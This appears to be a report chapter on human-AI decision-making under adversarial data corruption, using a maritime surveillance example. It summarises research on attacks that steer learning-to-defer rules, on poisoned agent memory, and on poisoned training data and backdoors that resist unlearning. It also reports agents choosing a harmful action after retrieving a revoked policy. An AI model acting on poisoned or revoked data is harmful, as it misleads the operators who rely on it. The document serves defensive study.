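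AI advice can also make people less willing to say they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without advice declined to answer 35% of the time, compared with 1% for people with access to it. Offering money for accuracy raised that 1% only to 7%. When no money was at stake, 27% of answers were right without the advice and 7% with it. "I can't tell" is often the best record an officer can make about a doubtful ship, and the officer is more likely to make it before the assistant has answered.

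A first judgment does not stop people from moving afterwards. Researchers measure the movement by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An officer who starts with an estimate of 20%, sees the assistant's 80% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts who examined tissue samples gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure. Going halfway is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgment. If the advice comes from a spoofed feed, the officer has moved 30 points because of false data. But the initial 20% is still on record, so a colleague can ask what changed the officer's mind.

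### When the officer and the assistant disagree

Separate human and AI judgments will sometimes conflict, so the team needs a rule for choosing between them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule in which a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

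The researchers compared this tie-break rule with ordinary AI advice on 10 datasets, which contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people and covered medical images, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. They applied the rule afterwards to answers that people had given without AI, so nobody worked under it. The rule was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

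The tie-break rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, as it was in 77% of cases, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. By these figures, advice becomes the better method once the AI is right less than about 53% of the time, and a successful attack could easily push the AI's accuracy that low.

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. This seems to conflict with the older experiments in which wrong advice caused many errors. One possible reason is that in at least two of the datasets, on deepfakes and rearrest, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

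The second person, who had no advice, rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. This suggests that the cases the AI got wrong were hard for people too. Cases that an attacker falsifies are not necessarily hard for a person with a radar display, so a second officer might do better, unless the attacker picks hard cases.

The next table applies these methods to the earlier example, assuming that the officer's and the assistant's errors are independent. The officer is wrong 20% of the time, and the assistant is wrong 10% of the time normally and 60% under attack. The second row uses the earlier invented figures for an officer who sees the advice first, and the third uses the 34% and 80% from Berger and colleagues.

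| Method | Right in normal conditions | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80% | 80% |
| Officer sees the advice, then judges | 90.5% | 68% |
| Officer judges, sees the advice, then may revise | 84.5% | 73% |
| Officer and assistant judge separately, second officer breaks ties | 93% | 77% |

Under attack, none of these methods beats the officer alone. The tie-break rule needs an assistant that is right more than half the time, which is less than the two-thirds calculated earlier for an officer who sees the advice first.

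Disagreements also become more common under attack, rising in this example from 26 ships in 100 to 56. That increase is a useful warning, but a centre will see it only if it records both judgments. The extra disagreements also double the second officer's work, which an attacker may intend.

Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled people as tie-breakers, since tie-breakers see only the disputed cases. Compared with ordinary advice, the least accurate people gained 17 points when a highly accurate person broke their ties and lost about a point when the tie-breaker was poor.

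### Scheduling human checks of a drone's position

An officer with hundreds of tracks can't judge each one independently. Elfar and colleagues developed a method for deciding when a drone should prompt its operator to compare the camera picture with the map. As described earlier, operators can do this fairly well. The method models the mission as a game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which an attacker plays against the drone and its operator as a team.

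The attacker knows both the drone's true position and the position its navigation system reports, while the drone has only the reported one. The operator sees the reported position on a map and a camera picture from the true position, and may or may not notice a mismatch. The operator's chance of judging correctly depends on how similar the two places are. For example, two districts with the same street pattern are easy to confuse. To estimate this chance, the researchers had people rate the similarity of 100 pairs of places, and trained a model to predict the ratings from roads, terrain and landmarks.

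Standard software for solving games would produce a plan that depends on the attacker's moves, such as "turn east if the attacker has pushed you west". The drone can't follow such a plan because it doesn't know what the attacker has done. Elfar and colleagues got round this by delaying the attacker's moves in the calculation:

1. The drone makes several moves, which change only its believed position. The software stores them.
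2. When a check is due, the software plays out the attacker's possible responses to the stored moves. This gives the places where the drone could really be.
3. The software calculates the chance that the operator judges correctly. After a correct check, the drone has its true position and a new round starts from there. After a failed one, it flies on with its old belief.

The delay doesn't alter the game, since the drone could not have seen the attacker's moves before the check anyway.

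To build a schedule, the software first tries a check after one move, then after two, and so on. For each option, it looks for the route with the best chance of avoiding hazards, reaching a checkpoint and getting a correct check, whatever the attacker does. It repeats this from every place where the next round could start. Finally, it limits the total number of checks to represent the operator's limited attention, and calculates the chance of reaching the target under the worst possible attack.

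On the test map, the team needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching the target. The longer the drone waited, the less reliable a check became, probably because the attacker could then steer the drone to more places, including some that looked like the place on the map. In the first round, checking after six moves was a good compromise because it added less distance than nearby alternatives and was almost as reliable as checking after seven or eight.

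Computing time rises quickly with the number of moves. The software built the model for three moves in under three seconds, but took about an hour and a half for eight moves, which involved more than two million possible states. A drone team would have to compute such a schedule before take-off.

No operator flew a mission using the schedule. In a smaller test, people saw pictures of places and chose which was less likely to be confused with the target. People with enough time tended to choose places that an attacked drone could reach from the safer route, as the method predicts, but those under tight time limits showed no clear preference. The model also leaves out the operator's skill and workload, and assumes that the attacker can't interfere in the first round.

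The watch officer could use a much simpler version. If an attacker can shift a reported position by 20 metres a minute without setting off an alarm, a ship that AIS puts 3 kilometres outside the boundary can't actually be inside it until 150 minutes after its last reliable radar fix. For a ship 600 metres outside, the limit is 30 minutes. The officer can check each ship before its limit, starting with the ship whose limit is shortest.

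### Learning which cases to hand over

In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases which new ones it should decide itself and which it should pass to a person. It estimates a cost for each option and picks the lowest:

expected cost = chance of error + cost of asking

If the assistant has a 12% chance of misjudging a ship, its expected loss is 0.12, because using it adds no penalty. If the officer has a 5% chance of error and the centre adds a penalty of 0.04 for each interruption, the officer's expected loss is 0.09. The case therefore goes to the officer.

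Most of these systems treat the person's reliability as fixed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, added a record of the person's recent results, so that the system can hand over fewer cases to somebody who is getting tired. This improved decisions in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. But if false inputs during an attack cause the officer to make several mistakes, the system may stop handing over cases just when a person should be reviewing them.

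### Attacks on the hand-over

An attacker who makes the assistant's chance of error look like 6% instead of 12% keeps the ship's case from reaching the officer. An attacker can also send cases to the wrong person, or send someone more cases than they can handle.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked only the rule that assigns cases to decision-makers. They made small changes to images so that the rule chose the wrong decision-maker, while every decision-maker's answers stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%, and to 13.4% when the attack steered images to an expert known to be weak.

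For each possible recipient, their defence searches during training for the small change to the image that most alters the rule's scores, then penalises the rule for that alteration. This makes the trained rule less sensitive to small changes. It reached 49.8% under the general attack and 64.8% under the attack aimed at the weak expert.

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, extended the defence to systems that learn simultaneously to classify images and to hand them over. An attacker of such a system can change the label as well as the recipient. The table covers general attacks, with no chosen recipient. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of cases an attacker must alter before the defended system becomes more accurate than the undefended one.

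| Images | Undefended: no attack | Undefended: attack | Defended: no attack | Defended: attack | Defence pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object, assignment rule only | 72.8% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 15% |
| 10 kinds of object, learned together | 82.7% | 27.5% | 75.6% | 52.0% | 22% |
| Skin conditions, learned together | 83.4% | 30.8% | 81.8% | 71.1% | 4% |

The defence therefore reduces accuracy when there is no attack, by an amount that varies widely. Training is also slower, because the software has to search separately for every possible outcome. With 10 labels, three experts and 10 search steps for each, it needs 131 times as much computation.

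All the "experts" were programs. In the first study, they gave right answers at a set rate whatever the attacker did to the image, but a spoofed track may fool the officer who receives it as well as the machine. The mathematical guarantees show that the training aims at the right goal, not that every attack will fail.

*Forced Deferral* (2026) and *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describe the same weakness in systems where a small AI model passes hard questions to a larger one.

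A centre can also send some cases to the officer at random. An attacker who alters a ship's data can't influence a random draw. If the officer gets 5% of all cases this way and the attacker falsifies 40, the officer has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. For a single falsified ship, the chance is 5%.

### Ways of showing confidence and options

Once the officer has recorded a judgment, the assistant has to present its own. The 1994 experiment described earlier compared percentages, words and other ways of showing confidence. More recent studies have tested lists of plausible answers. One type, the conformal prediction set, should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The designer runs the system on past cases with known answers and finds the highest score cutoff that still keeps the right answer on the list that often. The list is short when the system's confidence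 is high ("tanker") and longer when it is low ("tanker, cargo ship or ferry").

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal sets with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer just as often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets in all three tasks, by a medium-sized margin, and their speed did not differ significantly in most comparisons. They apparently learned something useful about the system's uncertainty from the length of the conformal set.

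However, a set doesn't show which of its answers is most likely, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to use one. The officer has to know whether the chance that the ship is inside exceeds 75%, and can't tell that from the set "inside or outside". The promised 90% also depends on new cases resembling past ones, which an attacker can prevent.

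A system can also limit the actions people choose from. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. At each step, an AI system narrowed the possible actions, and the player chose from those that remained. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it, and more than 2% better than the AI playing alone.

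Narrowing the choice of actions is risky under attack because the best one may be left out. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested a similar risk with a list of treatments to avoid. When the list wrongly included a good treatment, the share of participants who chose the treatments on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Overall, though, a list of treatments to avoid changed decisions less than a recommended treatment or a list of options to consider.

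| Display | Effect on decisions | Weak point under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | No significant gain in accuracy, mostly slower | A shift of a few points can cross the officer's threshold |
| High, medium or low | No significant gain in accuracy, slightly faster | A tiny shift near a boundary changes the word, and a larger one elsewhere may not show |
| One proposed option | Helicopter pilots often missed better routes | One false answer becomes the starting point |
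| Several acceptable options | Pilots chose the best route more often | The attacker can add a bad option or remove a good one |
| Conformal prediction set | More accurate than fixed lists, usually no clear difference in speed | The list may be short and wrong |
| Narrowed set of actions | Better than people or the AI alone | The right action may be unavailable |

For the ship near the closed area, a confidence level expressed in words and a short list of explanations would probably help the officer more than "80%" alone. The officer should also be able to view the exact figure and choose an explanation that is not on the list.

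### Weighting people by their brain signals

A team can give more weight to its more confident members, but this helps only if confident people tend to be right. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested whether brain activity is a better guide than confidence when an AI system misleads everyone at once.

Seventeen people watched a virtual landscape from a drone and decided whether each object was a target. An AI system marked objects red for "target" and blue for "non-target", and participants knew it was sometimes wrong. After each decision, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A cap of 32 electrodes recorded their brain activity throughout the task. For each person, the researchers trained a classifier on the signals from around the time the coloured mark appeared, before most decisions.

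The participants worked alone. The researchers then combined the recorded answers to simulate every possible team of eight, 24,310 in all. The table shows the results in dim light, the harder condition.

| How the team decides | All trials | Trials with a wrong AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
| Answers weighted by reported confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Classifier's labels weighted by neural confidence | 91.4% | 68.3% |
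| Mix of reported and neural confidence | 93.3% | 63.2% |
| Best individual | 91.0% | 82.6% |

Majority voting does poorly when team members' judgments are not independent. When the AI was wrong, majority votes by teams of two were right 46.5% of the time, and teams of eight did worse because most members had followed the same false mark. The neural method was much more accurate on these trials, though less accurate than the best individual, whom a real team could not identify in advance. Over all trials, it was barely more accurate than the method based on reported confidence.

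The study can't show that neural confidence is a better way to weight people's answers than the confidence they report, because both the votes and their weights changed in the third row. The votes were the participants' own answers in the first two rows and the classifier's labels in the third.

The 68.3% may also be too high. The researchers kept training and test data apart while tuning each person's classifier, but then seem to have applied the finished classifier to all of that person's trials, including those used to train it. Classifiers usually do better on their training data.

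The 24,310 teams are all combinations of the same 17 people, so the sample is smaller than that number suggests. The paper's significance tests treat these overlapping teams as separate evidence. Majority votes were right 99.0% of the time when the AI was right, which implies that the AI was wrong in about 17% of trials, or roughly 25 per person. Simulated team members also couldn't talk to each other, so nobody could ask why a colleague disagreed with the mark.

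A fairer test would weight people's own answers by neural confidence and use only trials that were not used to train the classifiers. The researchers next plan to try the method with live teams. Before it could help on a night watch, each officer would need a working electrode cap and a classifier trained on their own brain signals.

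## Acting and recovering when data may be corrupted

After comparing judgments with the assistant, the officer still has to decide what to do about the ship. In the earlier example, doubt about the AIS feed left the officer 69% confident that the ship was in the closed area. The officer can send the patrol boat, hold it back, wait for more reports or pay for a check.

### Acting, waiting and checking

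Suppose the probability of an intrusion is 0.69, a wrongful interception means a loss of 3 units, and a missed intrusion means a loss of 1. Sending the boat has an expected loss of 0.31 × 3 = 0.93, and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.69 × 1 = 0.69. An instant check that establishes whether there is an intrusion, at a loss of 0.2, is much better than either.

Real checks take time, and a ship inside the area does harm in the meantime. Suppose each minute of delay does 1% of the harm of a missed intrusion. The expected loss from checking is then

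0.2 + (confidence that the ship is inside) × (minutes ÷ 100).

| Choice | Expected loss at 69% confidence | Expected loss at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send the boat now | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Hold it back | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Check for 10 minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Check for 30 minutes | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Check for 90 minutes | 0.82 | 1.01 |

At 69% confidence, a check is worth making if it takes less than 71 minutes. If it would take longer, it is better to hold the boat back without checking. At 90% confidence the limit is 11 minutes, and if the check would take longer, it is better to send the boat at once. An attacker who lowers the officer's confidence from 90% to 69% can therefore gain more than an hour, even if the officer makes the best choice every time.

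Waiting makes sense if useful evidence is already on its way. If a routine patrol report due in 20 minutes will settle the matter, waiting for it has an expected loss of 0.69 × 0.20 = 0.14, which is less than the loss from an instant check. If no new evidence arrives, the officer has lost 20 minutes and is still 69% confident.

An imperfect check can still be useful. One that is right 90% of the time, whether the ship is inside or outside, would bring the expected loss to 0.36 if it were instant. But looking up the ship on a website that shows the same AIS feed adds 0.2 to the expected loss and provides no new information. If the officer mistakes the website's data for confirmation and sends the boat, the expected loss rises to 1.13.

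### Five steps of recovery

The centre also has to repair its picture of the situation, whatever happens to the ship. The table lists the steps in order, with the records each one needs.

| Step | What the centre does | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Stops using the AIS feed in estimates, but keeps recording it | Raw data with times of arrival |
| Fall back | Uses radar and sightings that don't depend on AIS or GPS | A list of what each source depends on |
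| Trace | Finds every estimate, summary and order that used the feed | The evidence behind each conclusion, including its version and weight |
| Restore | Rebuilds the picture from evidence it still trusts | Dated copies of the system's state that an attacker can't alter |
| Readmit | Compares the feed with radar, then gradually relies on it again | The result of every comparison |

The first step is to isolate suspect data, because an assistant with a memory can keep reusing a false entry. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes how ordinary searches of an AI agent's memory return false facts as evidence for later answers. When half the facts in memory were false, answers scored between 0.23 and 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ranking entries by relevance or recency doesn't solve this, because a false position can be as relevant and recent as a true one.

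The best fallback depends on which part of the system the attacker reached. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned experiment in which malware changes a drone's route and may also falsify the pilot's display to hide the change. The pilot can reset the navigation software and reload the original flight plan, steer manually, land the drone, call in another one or abort the mission. For some of these options, a monitoring program predicts how much of the system they would restore and how long they would take. The paper reports from earlier work that operators without special preparation could not respond in time or choose reliably.

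SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the simulator experiment that followed, in which pilots from the Air Force Institute of Technology chose between recovery options that traded quality against time. The watch officer faces the same trade-off. A quick switch to radar loses the ships' names, while a full rebuild of the picture might take an hour.

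### Finding and replacing affected conclusions

Suppose the assistant started with even odds that the ship was inside, then AIS and a patrol report each multiplied those odds by 4, making it 94% confident. Removing AIS leaves odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If the patrol crew also took the position from AIS, the assistant's confidence should return to 50%. The officer can't work out which correction to make from a log that contains only "94%".

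Early AI programs recorded which premises supported each conclusion, so they could withdraw the conclusion if a premise failed. *PACMI* (2026) applies this idea to the memories of language model agents. Links between these memories are harder to find, because a model has to infer from ordinary language which memories the new evidence affects. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores each lesson with a link to the past task it came from, so the agent can return to the original record when a lesson lacks detail or conflicts with another.

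Marking a record as invalid is not enough if the assistant can still retrieve it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems with nine language models. They gave each system an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. None of the systems enforced the change in every case. Two returned both policies, one of them only after the researchers changed a default setting. These two systems ranked the old policy higher in every scenario, and the agents then chose the harmful action in more than 40% of trials. The agents saw the text of the policies but not which one was still valid.

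Shen and colleagues built a filter that checks each record's status when an agent reads it. The filter withheld old policies if it could detect that they were invalid, or if two policies stated incompatible values. At the operations centre, a similar filter could keep the assistant from using a cancelled permit for the ship.

It may be simpler to discard the assistant's conclusions and have it read the trusted sources again. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared these approaches using hospital records and two small, older language models. In 288 attempts, neither model listed a drug from a withdrawn record under either approach. The software had already removed the withdrawn record and everything derived from it, so this result mainly confirms that the software worked.

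For short records, building memories and repairing only the affected ones took about four times as much text processing as re-reading. With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory took less processing than re-reading everything once it had been used 2 to 14 times, but re-reading only the permitted sources took the least at every length. One night's reports about one ship are probably short enough to re-read. However, Chu's tests had no attacker, and the software was told exactly which record to withdraw.

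The centre also has to know when the attack began. If the drift of 20 metres a minute described earlier starts at 22:00 and someone notices it at 23:00, a copy of the system's state saved at 22:30 contains an error of 600 metres.

### Why poisoned training data is harder to remove

The officer could remove the AIS report by dividing the odds by 4, because its effect was separate from everything else. Training mixes the effects of different documents. Each one changes the model slightly, and the size of that change depends on what the model has already learned:

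new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error on the current document.

A toy model with a single parameter shows why it is hard to undo the effect of poisoned data after training. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training value. After a poisoned 8 and genuine values of 4 and 6, it goes to 4, stays at 4 and then rises to 5. Without the poison, it would have gone to 2 and then 4. The poisoned value initially added 4, but subtracting 4 at the end gives 1, not the correct 4. The reliable remedy is to train again without the poison, which is very expensive for a model with billions of parameters.

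Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a model without fully retraining it. *Position* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, across several types of attack and model, even though the researchers specified exactly which data was poisoned.

*MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the defender had identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer preserve an image classifier's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. As described earlier, further training on clean data removed one language model backdoor but barely affected another.

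An operations centre that suspects its model has been poisoned should probably replace the model instead of trying to clean it. An earlier version is safe only if its training ended before the poisoned data was introduced, and the centre may need the supplier's records to check this.

### Why people keep using corrected information

The officer can still remember a false report after it is deleted from the assistant's memory, and it may keep affecting the officer's judgment even after they learn that it is false. This is called the continued influence effect. In a classic experiment, people read about a warehouse fire and learned that flammable materials were in a closet. A later message corrected this, but many still used the materials to explain the fire. The effect can occur even if people remember the correction or were warned about the effect, according to *Comparing the use of open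 and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

Corrections usually help, but people who have seen a false claim corrected often still rely on it more than people who never saw it (*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*). Estimates of this remaining effect vary widely. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a very small effect (r = −0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations). An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking*, put it at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. If the effect is 0.1, the average person who saw the correction relies on the false claim more than about 54% of people who never saw the claim. If it is 0.75, that figure rises to about 77%.

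Researchers also dispute how much corrections help. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín found that corrections of science misinformation had no significant effect on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this result came from wrongly pooling two types of effect. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had combined studies of several correction approaches to judge debunking as a whole.

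A credible source can make a correction more effective if people know the source before they read the correction. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read a fictitious report about a waterworks shutdown. A journalist or a blogger blamed a company, and another journalist or blogger then retracted the accusation. When participants learned the source before reading each statement, a credible accuser strengthened the continued influence effect and a credible retractor weakened it by a similar amount. When they learned the source only afterward, neither source's credibility made a difference.

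Participants who didn't yet know the accuser's credibility believed the accusation about as much as those who knew it came from a journalist. A label such as "unconfirmed, from a tracking website" should therefore appear before a report, because adding it later may not undo the report's influence.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent and come from the source of the original error. They work less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people heard it repeatedly or if the correction came late. According to *Debunking*, false claims also persist more when people have thought of reasons for them. An officer who has already explained to a colleague why the ship entered the area may therefore be harder to correct.

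Hey and colleagues cite research in which an alternative explanation weakened the effect but often did not eliminate it. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that reminders made corrections last longer. A good correction for the watch officer might say that radar puts the ship three kilometres outside the area, that someone spoofed its GPS receiver, and that the 03:00 summary repeated the false position. The next shift should see the correction again. None of these studies tested military officers, so it is uncertain how much these measures would help them.

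### Language models and corrected information

Language models can also still be influenced by an earlier message after a later one has corrected it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash ambiguous requests for writing, planning or code, with a clarification either before or after the request. Pro succeeded on 42.8% of tasks when the ambiguous request came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first. For Flash, the figures were 45.7% and 55.4%. Some answers kept traces of the interpretation that the clarification had ruled out.

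Summarizing the conversation increased these traces, and 62.5% of summaries made an open question appear settled. In a small separate test, telling the model to discard its assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, so people should confirm these results. The experiment tested changes to a request, which may work differently from retracting a fact.

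*Lost with a Map* (2026) comes closer to testing outdated facts. It studied eight models in task-based conversations and found that earlier information could still affect their behaviour after newer information replaced it. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave models questions they could normally answer, along with false information that it told them to correct. Their accuracy remained 10% to 72% below its original level.

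It may also be easier to mislead a model than to correct it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated colleagues. Models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the colleagues were divided and 62.9% when the colleagues agreed on a wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the colleagues were divided and only 51.5% when the colleagues agreed on the right answer. Part of the gap probably arose because the questions models first got wrong were harder. The colleagues also gave no reasons, which may have made their corrections less useful.

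After a serious correction, the officer should probably start a new conversation that contains only the trusted reports. If the officer just tells the assistant to ignore the false position, that position and everything concluded from it will remain in the text the assistant reads.

### When to trust a restored system

After an attack, the officer most needs to know whether the attacker still has access, though people might regain trust in a repaired system simply by seeing it give right answers. Under the Beta formula described earlier, if errors count triple, an assistant with 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones that then makes 5 more errors needs 20 right answers in a row to regain its original level of trust. The formula ignores the cause of the errors, and it predicts real players' trust poorly.

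Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker still has access to the AIS feed. The centre compares 20 randomly chosen tracks with radar, and all of them match. How reassuring this is depends on what an attacker with access would be doing.

| Attacker's behaviour | Chance that all 20 tracks match | Chance that the attacker still has access |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies 10% of tracks | 12% | 3% |
| Falsifies 1% of tracks | 82% | 17% |
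| Waits | 100% | 20% |

If an officer quickly starts trusting the data again after an attack, an attacker can wait for good data to restore that trust and then send another false track. But an officer who keeps distrusting all the data lets the original attack keep working after the attacker has left, without further effort from the attacker.

The centre can avoid both mistakes by limiting its distrust to the receivers, area and hours that the attack affected, and by asking for evidence that the attacker's route is closed. For example, technicians might have replaced a stolen key or located the transmitter. The feed can then return in stages:

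1. The assistant records AIS positions but doesn't use them.
2. It uses an AIS position only if radar or another independent source supports it.
3. It uses AIS normally, while the centre keeps making random checks.

About 300 matching tracks in a row would be good evidence that an active attacker is falsifying less than 1% of tracks. If 1% were false, a run of that length would occur only about 5% of the time.

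Kim and colleagues expected that testing a repaired drone would dispel the pilot's doubts. But in their scenario, the attacker may also have falsified the control display, so a test that relied on it could give the pilot unjustified confidence.

### Attribution, mistrust and escalation between states

If the patrol boat stops the wrong ship, the ship's government may not know whether the cause was an order, a fault or an attack by someone else. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), written for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, examines this kind of problem through five scenarios in which attackers interfere with AI in military systems or critical infrastructure.

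RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* finds that attacks are hard to tell from ordinary AI malfunctions and attackers are hard to identify, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Identifying the attacker becomes even harder as non-state groups gain access to the same methods. Some command and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant for conventional forces could accidentally affect nuclear forces and cause escalation.

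RAND also concluded that AI systems that merely seem vulnerable can make UK defence less credible to allies and adversaries. An opponent might therefore benefit from claiming an attack that never took place. The five scenarios show how such crises could develop, but not how likely they are.

The Atlantic Council expects escalation to depend on targets, physical damage and casualties, whether or not AI is involved. It agrees that AI's speed and opacity increase the risk of miscalculation. On both accounts, a wrongful boarding in which someone dies would be much more dangerous than a false track that the centre catches in time.

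RAND recommends recovery plans and fallback options, reviews after serious incidents, and sharing information with allies. It also recommends clear red lines and channels of communication with adversaries. The centre's recovery records could help here, because its government could use the raw AIS and radar data to show why the boat went out. Releasing that data might also reveal how well the radar works, so the government should decide before an incident what it is willing to share.

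## Training people and testing teams

A recovery plan is useful only if the people on watch can carry it out. The centre can warn them about an attacker's methods, let them practise on simulated attacks, or teach them a fixed procedure for comparing explanations. Any of these might make officers better at telling false tracks from genuine ones, or might just make them more likely to call any track false.

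### Warning people in advance

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* explains that the usual form of advance warning, which psychologists call inoculation, combines a warning that someone may try to mislead you with a refutation of what they will claim. Some inoculations address a single false claim, and others address a technique that many false claims share. A technique-based warning for the watch officer might read, "Attackers may report that the radar is down just before they falsify an AIS track, so call the radar crew."

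The largest body of evidence favours inoculation. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of an earlier and much smaller re-analysis.

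Other studies have found that inoculation only makes people more suspicious. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed five inoculation experiments and found that people became more likely to call any tweet false, but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News* found much the same in its own data on Bad News, a game in which players spread fake news. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but its average covers many games and videos, some of which may only make people more suspicious.

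The benefit can also be small and narrow. In exploratory results from *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one inoculation made people very slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements that favoured delaying climate action. It did not make them better at recognising true statements, or false statements that supported climate action.

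A truck's instrument panel is more like a ship's instruments than news headlines are. In *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack*, Lanigan (2025) attacked the panel of a heavy truck while 50 people took turns driving it on real roads. One group got no warning, another was told that the truck might come under cyberattack, and a third got the warning and a short response protocol.

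Average reaction time was 30.3 seconds with no warning, 16.1 with the warning and 7.5 with the warning and protocol. Every driver with the protocol stopped. Without a warning, 83% of the professional drivers (apparently five of six) and 9% of the others (apparently one of eleven) stopped.

This is good evidence that a warning works better when people also know what to do. But the protocol seems to have called for stopping, so the 100% partly measures obedience. Lanigan also exposed every driver to an attack, so a driver who would have pulled over for any flickering gauge scored as well as one who recognised an attack. The experiment therefore can't show whether drivers became better at telling attacks from ordinary faults or only more suspicious. The warning came just before the drive, and its effect might be weaker months later.

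### Practising on simulated attacks

Organisations have far more experience of simulated attacks by email than of any other kind. In embedded phishing training, an employer sends staff a simulated phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Staff received ten different simulated emails. Four groups got different kinds of training page, and a control group saw only an error message.

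Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, which appears to mean two percentage points. How recently people had completed their annual security course made no significant difference.

One reason is that few people received much training. In a typical exercise, 10% of staff clicked on the lure, and only they saw the training page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material, so only about 2% of staff would finish the training in a typical month. Over the whole trial, however, more than 56% of staff clicked on at least one lure.

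People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed the static pages clicked on later lures more often.

Other randomised trials that Ho and colleagues review are no more encouraging. In a 15-month trial of 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found that trained staff failed more often than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for failing again. An earlier trial by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. Several studies without a randomised control group did find improvements.

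A control group matters because some lures caught 1–2% of staff and others about 30%. An employer that sent a hard-to-spot lure in January and an easy one in June could see its failure rate fall by 28 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything.

The benefits of lessons also fade. In earlier research on security courses, people did better on quizzes right after the course, but four to five months later they did no better than before it. In one study the improvement was gone after a month.

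These trials counted only clicks on fake emails, so they can't show whether people got better at telling fake emails from real ones or just became warier of links in general. An operations centre that drilled its officers only on false tracks would have the same problem, and might train them to reject genuine tracks.

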